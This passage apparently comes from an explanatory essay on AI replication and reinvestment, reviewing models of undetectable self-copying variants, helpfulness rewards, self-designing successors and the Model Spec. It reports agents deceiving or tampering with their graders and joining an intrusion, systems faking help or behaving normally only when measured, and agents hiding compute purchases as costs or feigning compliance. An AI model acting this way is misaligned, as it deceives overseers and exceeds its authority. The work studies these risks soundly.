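| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |

Halving a variant's deviation halves its advantage but cuts its chance of detection to a quarter, so a small enough deviation always spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that unless measurement is perfect, the only stable outcome is the one with no consumption.

The proof relies on large errors becoming gradually rarer until they vanish. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5 per cent chance of detecting a variant with h = 1.01, and could contain it by destroying the machines they caught.

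The theorem also doesn't cover speed. In the table, the fastest variant grows by 0.5 per cent a generation and takes about 140 generations to double. If the error were ten times smaller, it would take nearly 14,000 generations. So precise measurement gives people a very long time to find something better, though it may not make the economy permanently safe.

### Ways to stop the variant

One remedy the model leaves out is to reject more machines than the market would. Suppose a regulator orders the destruction of all machines with readings above 1.095 instead of 1.1. The variant with h = 1.01 then shrinks slightly each generation. The most successful version is now h = 1.005, which almost exactly replaces itself, and consumption falls by only about half a per cent. Individual buyers have no reason to follow this rule, because as long as variants are rare, a machine with a reading of 1.097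 is almost certainly a good one.

The assumption that machines copy themselves exactly is another weak point. A chip factory doesn't determine which AI model will run on its chips. If owners reinstalled trusted software on a random tenth of new machines, the growth factor of the h = 1.1 variant would fall to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and it would slowly die out even if nobody could recognise it. In the efficient economy a machine produces only 2 units, so no variant can more than double in a generation, and reinstalling software on just over half of new machines would stop any variant. This remedy needs a clean copy of the software, and it fails if the systems that install it have the same fault. Ely and Szentes point to the use of AI in training other AI, where people have less control over what the next system inherits.

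The model also fixes h, but a real system could change it in response to prices or inspections. Ely and Szentes expect flexibility to help invaders, since it gives them more ways to spread. For example, a machine could make the normal number of copies only while somebody was measuring it. Flexibility could also help owners, who could program machines to make copies only when they receive an order.

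Finally, firms in the model can't refuse a version they can't recognise, and they don't discard surplus machines. If they could scrap machines at random for free and kept the stock at its most useful size, a takeover by the h = 1.1 version would lower consumption only from 1 to about 0.90. But versions with a higher h would still make up a growing share of the machines, and consumption would fall to 0.34 at h = 2 and to zero at h = 4. Ely and Szentes also say that free disposal doesn't qualitatively change their analysis. People acting together could cut off the electricity, but no single firm in the model can do that for everyone.

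Competition therefore won't reliably remove a tendency that buyers can't see. The danger depends mostly on how much of the copying people leave to the machines.

### Repair as a reward for helping people

People might also give AI systems a reason to be useful. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), people reward useful systems by repairing them.

Their model follows lineages of AI, such as a family of AI models that share the same weights and infrastructure. A lineage consists of instances, each a fixed amount of compute running a copy of the AI model. An instance can put all its resources into replication or spend a fraction c of them on helping people. In most generations, lineages grow faster the less they help. But in each generation, with probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, and its instances then need repair to survive. People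 repair a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s.

Helping people then works as insurance. Suppose failures occur in 5 per cent of generations, helping uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources, people repair only helpful instances, and the AI can't repair itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure wipes it out, while one that always helps survives but grows more slowly in every normal generation. The lineage with the highest long-run growth has half its instances helping, for the same reason that the investor in "How much the owners of AI save" does best by keeping some of her money in cash.

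More generally, the share of helpful instances that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + k) / (2s − 1)

where k is the lineage's capacity to repair itself divided by people's capacity to repair it. The formula applies when s is above one half, and the share can't go below 0 or above 1. With the same failure rate and cost as before, it gives:

| People's accuracy (s) | AI's own repair capacity (k) | Share that helps |
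|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 74% or less | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 31% |
| 100% | 0.53 or more | 0% |

AI's dependence on people doesn't by itself give helpful lineages an advantage. If helpful AI makes people richer and better able to maintain computers, every lineage benefits, including those that did nothing to help. Helping gives a lineage an advantage only if people direct their own help to the instances that helped them.

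They can also do this in normal times, with extra money or chips. If people are 95 per cent accurate and helping takes 10 per cent of an instance's normal resources, a reward worth about 11 per cent of those resources is enough to make every instance help. This is probably more practical than waiting for disasters, because people can offer the reward in every generation.

### How the reward can disappear

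A lineage that becomes good at repairing itself has less to gain from helping people. If it can put resources into its own repairs, it puts them all into either self-repair or helping people, whichever yields more repair for the same amount. A small improvement in self-repair can therefore end its helpfulness entirely. Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can repair only a fixed number of systems, each system in a larger population gets less help on average, so its own repair capacity matters more.

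People may also stop rewarding the helpful systems, because checking which ones were helpful takes effort and everybody benefits from the result. Lo and Zhao find that selection among people eliminates those who check too, if they get no extra benefit from it. A private benefit can sustain the checking, but only once enough people do it.

AI that is somewhat helpful may still not help enough to keep the human population growing. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI raises human population growth, that self-directed AI lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common relative to people. In one set of 1,000 simulations that started from identical conditions and differed only in the timing of failures, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to secure continued human growth in 52 per cent of runs. An AI population that can't repair itself at all can't drive people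 to extinction, because it shrinks when the human population shrinks.

Penalising unhelpful systems favours helpful ones only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. In Lo and Zhao's example, people misjudge one system in ten, and a penalty reduces the number of copies a system can make. Helping people reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking help by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Helpful systems win if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Systems that ignore people win if it is smaller, and fakers win if it is larger, because they avoid the penalty while honest systems are sometimes penalised by mistake.

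Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, deceiving or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence that AI agents already try to fool their testers, although selection over many generations need not have caused the behaviour.

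The model's main weakness is that it treats the instances of a lineage as making separate choices, though copies of one model often behave similarly. If they all acted alike, a lineage would gain nothing from a mixture of helping and not helping, and the best lineage would either always help or never help. Selection can also be slow. In three of Lo and Zhao's cases, the population took between 600 and 2,200 training cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to approach the favoured share. Developers would have redesigned the systems many times by then. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions because the quantities behind them are hard to estimate.

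### AI systems that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), each AI system proposes successors, and people decide how much compute those successors get. That amount is the system's *fitness*. Copying errors are a poor description of how AI systems change if they design their own replacements, because a successor can differ greatly from the system that proposed it.

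A system with high fitness can still lose in the long run. Suppose people give system A enough compute for 3 successors, but give each of its descendants only enough for 1. System B and all its descendants get enough for 1.5 on average. In the fourth generation, A has 3 descendants and B has about 5. Long-run success therefore depends on how much compute a system's whole line of descendants receives. Harris measures this with a "lineage exponent", the line's average growth factor per generation over the long run.

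Average fitness doesn't have to rise, because each system could design a successor worse than itself, and people can fund only what the systems propose. Harris proves that fitness approaches its highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever reproduces itself. Locked copies preserve each good design, so a run of bad successors can't destroy it.

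Higher fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. Suppose evaluators award up to 10 points for a system's ability, and a system can trick them into awarding up to 3 more. If higher-scoring systems get more compute, and the two traits evolve independently, selection under Harris's conditions leads towards 13 points, the maximum for both ability and deception. Similarly, a company that let its agents argue for their own compute budgets would select for persuasive arguments as well as useful work.

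Harris suggests using automated tests instead of human judgement to allocate compute. Systems might still find ways to cheat the tests, but deceiving people would no longer get them compute. The model leaves out communication between AI systems, and its systems can't change their designs in response to rivals or people. They also can't combine code from several ancestors, which real developers do constantly.

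### Breeding and blind selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance, and differences in how often variants reproduce. He also argues that competition will push companies and governments to give the most effective systems more autonomy. He expects those systems to be deceptive and to seek power, because selection usually rewards selfishness.

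*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) replies that dog breeding meets the same three conditions and has produced many obedient animals. It argues that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders stopped aggressive dogs from having puppies. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and sell, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild.

Competition between companies doesn't have to favour dangerous products. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer in a competitive market, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than an aircraft and is harder to understand, but they don't think either difference makes selection blind. People can select for the traits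 they want without understanding the mechanism, as breeders did for centuries before anyone knew how inheritance worked.

The comparison with breeding holds only for traits people can see. A breeder who knows nothing about genes still notices when a dog bites. The buyers in Ely and Szentes choose every machine they purchase, as breeders choose their animals, but they can't detect small differences in h, so they end up with nothing to consume. The stricter rejection rule works because it makes buyers act more like cautious breeders, who would rather lose a few good animals than keep a bad one.

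Breeders also sometimes want dangerous animals. Boudry and Friederich give the example of fighting dogs and warn against treating "domesticated" as a synonym for "safe". Companies may well want an agent that reinvests heavily, especially if that increases their market value. Human control over copying can therefore prevent expansion that owners don't want, but there may still be more expansion than the public would have chosen.

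Both sides agree that AI systems that reproduced without supervision and competed for resources could become a grave danger. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". Even then, they think intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

Researchers continued to argue in 2026 about how near that danger is. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry (2026) counts current methods that improve models through repeated variation and selection as breeding, because people set the goals and control reproduction at each stage. Müller and colleagues answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions when the harm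 could be irreversible.

Boudry seems right about most AI systems today. OpenAI's agents can start other agents to help them, but developers still decide which model comes next. But the two categories will blur as AI systems do more of the work of training their successors. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable limits to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to require controls. One possible limit compares how fast systems copy themselves with how often people replace the copies. A version that makes 10 per cent more copies than its rivals can't spread if people replace more than about 9 per cent of those copies with software they trust. Regulators could therefore ask companies to report how often they replace or re-approve the software on each system.

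## Whether an agent's propensity to reinvest is a matter of alignment

The machines in Ely and Szentes's model take over an economy without having any goals. An AI agent that manages a budget could expand for a different reason, because its training left it with a disposition to buy more computing power. The argument for treating that disposition as a matter of alignment has four premises and a conclusion:

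1. Companies will give AI agents discretion over resources.
2. Owners' instructions will not settle how much to reinvest.
3. Where the instructions run out, the agent's own disposition decides.
4. Small differences in reinvestment compound into large ones.
5. The agent's disposition therefore has to match what people want.

### How well the premises hold

Agents have little discretion so far, so the premise is a forecast. It is more likely to hold for small purchases than for large ones, because a company with thousands of coding agents can't have a manager approve every hour of chip time, but its board has time to discuss a data centre.

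Instructions can settle more than the argument implies. Suppose a company earns 100 and has running costs of 60, and its owner tells the agent to pay out half of the profit and reinvest the rest. That instruction fixes reinvestment at 20, unless the agent also decides what counts as a running cost. If it buys 10 of extra compute and records the purchase as a cost of serving customers, profit falls to 30, the owner gets 15, and reinvestment rises to 25, although the agent has still paid out half of the profit it reports. A cap on running costs would limit this, but the agent could still record extra compute as a running cost until it reached the cap.

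An agent whose instructions don't cover a decision can also ask its owner, and then its own disposition doesn't affect the outcome. But asking takes up the owner's time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, warns that users who have to confirm trivial steps may get used to confirming everything. Owners will therefore leave some decisions to the agent. Experiments have not yet established whether an agent's choices in such cases reflect a stable disposition, as "What AI agents decide about money and computing power" explains.

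If 100 of capital grows by 10 per cent a year, it becomes 673 after 20 years. At 12 per cent it becomes 965, which is 43 per cent more. In the earlier growth example, an agent would cause this difference by reinvesting 64 per cent of output instead of 60. The owner would receive 18 in the first year instead of 20, but after about six years her annual income would be higher than if the agent had reinvested 60 per cent. Whether the extra growth harms her depends on when she needs the money.

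The lean has to persist, however. An agent that reinvests 64 per cent one year and 56 per cent the next ends up with 671 after 20 years, almost the same as if it had always reinvested 60. The owner also has to miss it. If she notices after three years, her company is only 5.6 per cent larger than she wanted, and a single special dividend would fix that. A shared lean would be harder to notice. If many companies use copies of the same model, the copies may all lean the same way, in which case no owner could discover the problem by comparing her company with the others.

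### Reasons to expect a high propensity

The premises don't show whether an agent would tend to reinvest. The usual reason to expect it to want more resources is that they help with almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to prove theorems would both do better with more money and chips. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same means.

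*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that resources would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue resources, and that many agents will pursue them so far that humanity permanently loses control. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

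This objection is strong against predictions of catastrophe but much weaker against the argument about reinvestment, because an agent can lean four percentage points towards buying compute without breaking a law or hurting anyone. Thorstad himself accepts that most people pursue money to some degree.

He also doubts that advanced systems would misunderstand their goals as badly as older, simpler ones did. He told GPT-4o that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when it has a task to finish. The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, for example, could probably have explained why they shouldn't do that.

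Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved, roughly, that if one choice leaves more possible futures than another, it is the better choice under at least as many ways of assigning rewards to those futures as the other is. An agent that lets people shut it down has only one possible future, so staying on is better under most reward assignments.

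Thorstad replies that counting possible rewards doesn't show which ones training will produce. The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the futures. In his example, a designer replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, and the theorem then favours going there. The same problem arises with dividends. The count favours buying chips if that leads to ten options and paying out is only one, but it favours paying out if the modeller lists fifty charities that could receive the payout.

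In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. In a single choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, so he finds no general tendency to acquire resources. He does find three narrower biases, towards preserving its desires, leaving less to chance, and keeping later choices open. In one example, the agent sees a new prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. With ten prizes, it will wait on the first day about nine times in ten, because the first prize is its favourite only one time in ten.

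These biases don't clearly favour reinvestment in AI. Cash keeps more options open today than chips, which lose value quickly, although chips that earn a good return pay for more options later. Better AI may also leave more to chance because, as Gallow points out, an agent can't easily predict what it will choose after enhancing its own mind.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a modest version of instrumental convergence. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. A rational agent never does worse by gaining options without losing any. Gaining money, energy or compute roughly fits this description because they are useful for so many ends. But most real choices give up some options to gain others, and then the agent's goals matter.

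One of Tarsney's proofs uses a choice that can be applied to a company deciding between cash and compute. Suppose the company has four possible futures, including bankruptcy and a spectacular success. With a cash reserve, the agent can rule out any one future and face equal chances of the other three. With more compute, it can raise the chance of any one future to a half, which leaves a sixth for each of the others. An agent that cares only about avoiding bankruptcy should keep the cash, since it can then rule bankruptcy out. An agent that cares only about the spectacular success should buy the compute, which raises the chance of that success from a third to a half.

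Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting how agents behave in a world of many powerful actors, but more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of near-total control. Agents that manage company budgets have no such chance today.

So the philosophical argument is only a weak reason to expect a high reinvestment propensity. Commercial training is probably a stronger one, because developers train agents to succeed at business tasks, companies keep the ones that succeed, and an agent that expands in a growing market will often look successful.

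### Goals, horizons and limits that would keep it low

Acquiring resources can get in the way of a goal. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to build up its capabilities would delay the delivery. Many business tasks, such as filing a tax return, are like this.

A short horizon has a similar effect, because new capacity may not earn back its cost in time. In the earlier growth example, capacity returns 30 per cent a year after depreciation, so an agent that discounts future income at a higher rate shouldn't buy it, even with no end date.

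A target that the agent only has to meet offers less protection than one might expect. If the owner asks for a return of at least 5 per cent, a plan that buys a little compute and one that buys a great deal may both satisfy her.

External limits work whatever the agent wants, as long as it can't get around them. For example, an owner could have her bank move all surplus cash out of the company's account at the end of each month, which would leave even an eager agent little money for expansion. Developers could also train agents to dislike gaining power. Tarsney notes that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, but developers know something about those goals because they choose the training.

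### The case that ownership and law are the real problem

Suppose developers solved the technical problem, so that every agent reinvested exactly as its owner wished. If an owner wanted to reinvest 90 per cent of output, the public would live with the same data centres, electricity bills and concentration of wealth whether an agent or a human manager carried out the order. Human executives already make such decisions, as when Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's cash into data centres instead of share buybacks. On this view, the reinvested share depends on who owns AI and what the law lets them do with it, and making agents more obedient would change neither.

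The growth example supports this view, because owners' wishes can move the share much further than a slight lean in an agent:

| What happens | Reinvested share | Yearly growth | 100 of capital after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows an instruction to reinvest 60 per cent | 60% | 10% | 673 |
| The agent leans slightly towards compute | 64% | 12% | 965 |
| The owner orders a much higher share | 90% | 25% | 8,674 |

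Perfect obedience would not stop wealth from concentrating. In Becker's model economy, the most patient household ends up with all the capital even though nobody disobeys. A capital tax or a purchase licence would work as well on an obedient agent as on a human manager, which is another reason to see reinvestment as a problem for legislators.

But if an owner has never thought about what to do with spare chip time, her agent has no wish of hers to follow. The agent's own disposition then determines how that time is used, regardless of who holds the shares. The owner may also be unable to see what she has bought, which is why the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model end up with nothing to consume.

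Obedient agents would also make owners more powerful. Human employees can resist a spending plan, as OpenAI's employees resisted Sam Altman's dismissal, but perfectly obedient agents would carry out the plan. This could prevent employees from blocking a prudent board's decisions, but it could also remove the last check on a reckless owner.

### Alignment with the operator and with society

Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish *direct alignment* from *social alignment* in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). A directly aligned AI system pursues its operator's goals. A socially aligned system also serves the broader goals of society, including the interests of people who are affected but have no say in how the operator uses it.

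Direct and social alignment can conflict, as with the unit of capacity in the earlier example, which is profitable for its owners but leaves society worse off overall. An agent that buys it on their orders is directly aligned but socially misaligned. Better training could help the agent recognise the owners' wishes, but the owners would still want the unit. A government could change what they want by charging them for the accident risk, which Korinek and Balwit would count as a way of achieving social alignment.

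In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over society even if no AI system disobeyed. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition pushes each institution to hand more of its work to AI, and changes in the economy, culture and government reinforce one another.

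The share of output that companies reinvest could rise even if each agent does what its operator asks. If companies reinvest 60 per cent of output, consumers and public services receive the other 40 per cent, and producers compete to supply them. At 90 per cent, consumers and public services receive only a tenth, and most producers serve companies that are building more AI.

States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many give citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. People who keep the vote and some of the capital may likewise be able to redirect AI income before their labour loses its value. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but they cannot show how fast it would work or how hard it would be to reverse.

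### What developers' rules leave open

Developers can try to set an agent's disposition through training, and some publish the rules they use. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec allows models to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions. It bars them from gathering compute, data or other resources as an end in itself, and from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other companies that sell language models. The ban on pursuing revenue bears directly on reinvestment, because an agent that buys more AI from its own developer spends its operator's money and enriches the company that trained it.

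An agent also needs an agreed scope that covers acceptable costs and a time when it must stop. It needs explicit permission to acquire resources or start other agents, and any agents it starts must respect the same limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before it books a trip to London. An agent with such a deadline couldn't carry out a 20-year reinvestment plan unless somebody kept renewing its authority.

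The rules allow an agent the resources it needs for its task, and a task like "grow this business" could justify a very wide range of purchases. If the user's wishes are unclear, the model should generally assume they resemble those of an average, reasonable person, and ask before doing anything costly. That assumption gives little guidance on what to do with profits, since reasonable people save anywhere from none to most of their income. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

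When an operator's wishes conflict with society's interests, OpenAI mostly wants its models to follow the operator, within fixed limits on serious harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, which it does not want models to pursue autonomously. A model that thought the world was investing too much in AI would therefore not be allowed to hold back its operator's money. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, but none of the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) deals with spending or resources.

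Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company uses it directly in training and relies more on principles than on rigid rules, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. A few constraints are absolute, including one against acting to "kill or disempower" humanity, which Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) describes. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. Buying chips without the operator's approval could break that rule, but reinvesting every dollar with approval normally would not. Anthropic gives no formula for how much of a company's profit an agent should reinvest.

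### Four cases

Suppose an owner tells her agent to maximise long-run profit, and it never pays a dividend. It may be doing what she asked. If new capacity earns 30 per cent a year, the company could turn a profit of 40 into 52 next year and about 68 the year after, so waiting always looks better. She isn't necessarily worse off, because she can sell some of her shares. If she wanted income, the fault lies in her instruction, which had no end date. The agent would be misaligned with her if she asked for a dividend and it hid the cash.

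A different agent has a $10,000 budget and a task that needs $6,000 of compute, and it spends the other $4,000 on more compute. A modest reserve might be sensible, but buying this much extra capacity without approval is diversion, and the agent is misaligned with its operator even if the purchase later turns out to be profitable. OpenAI's rules make no exception for unapproved actions that seem to be in the user's interest. The operator should still find out why it happened. If the agent overestimated what the task needed, better forecasting could solve the problem, but a preference for compute would probably show up again in other tasks.

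An agent that refuses a profitable expansion its owner ordered is also misaligned with her, because it reinvests less than she wants. In the example of private and social returns, refusing to buy the unit benefits society only if expected accident losses are high enough, and the agent may not know whether they are. Letting every agent veto investments based on its own estimate would be dangerous. Refusal is easier to defend when the order is illegal or could cause grave harm, and when the agent refuses openly. An agent that pretended to comply but bought fewer chips would leave its owner unable to correct a mistake.

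An agent that owned itself and saved everything it earned would have no operator to disobey, so direct alignment wouldn't apply. If the law ever allowed such ownership, this agent would be the clearest case in which the propensity to reinvest is a matter of alignment, because nobody else could decide what happened to the money. Its developers and the legislators who let it own property would share responsibility for the result.

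### Strategy-stealing and unequal patience

If such agents existed, people might try to keep their share of the world's wealth by investing in the same way. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) examines this idea. The name comes from game theory. In some symmetric games an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

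Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a comparable one that would give them a similar amount of "flexible influence". This is influence they can later use for whatever they decide they want. Under this assumption, if people and the AI systems that serve them start with 99 per cent of all wealth, they should be able to keep about 99 per cent. Christiano treats the assumption as a premise for arguments about AI safety and discusses several ways it could fail.

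People can copy an AI system's investments and still fall behind if they are less patient and spend more of the income. Suppose everyone earns 10 per cent a year, people spend half of what they earn, and an unaligned AI saves everything. If the AI starts with 1 per cent of all wealth, it will own half after about 99 years. At a return of 30 per cent, that takes about 37 years.

Christiano answers that only people who care about the long-run future need to keep up with the AI. Suppose the AI holds 1 per cent of total wealth, people who save as much as it does hold 20 per cent, and people who spend half their income hold 79 per cent. The spenders' share gradually becomes negligible, while the patient people stay 20 times as rich as the AI. The AI's share rises from 1 per cent to almost 5 per cent and then stops. He therefore describes its greater patience as a one-time advantage.

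Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that this could still be a serious loss. People might decide, after more thought, that they should have cared more about the long term, but by then they would have spent the money. He also saw a conflict between wanting an aligned agent to respect its user's wishes and wanting it to compete with other AIs. An agent that respects its user's short-term wishes, even mistaken ones, may lose to an AI that plans for the distant future.

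Christiano replied that a short-term wish can be broad. A user could ask the agent to make her money and keep her in control of the company and its profits. The agent could then reinvest heavily for decades while she kept the right to stop it. Dai pointed out that Christiano had elsewhere given much narrower examples of such wishes, like scheduling an appointment. Dai's criticism seems fair for an agent with ordinary instructions, because a request to schedule an appointment doesn't authorize it to accumulate wealth on the user's behalf.

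People who wanted to keep up with AI systems that own themselves would therefore need to give their own agents a high propensity to reinvest, or change who can own capital. If the law barred AI systems from owning anything, people could keep spending half their income without falling behind those systems, although they would still fall behind the people who reinvested the most.
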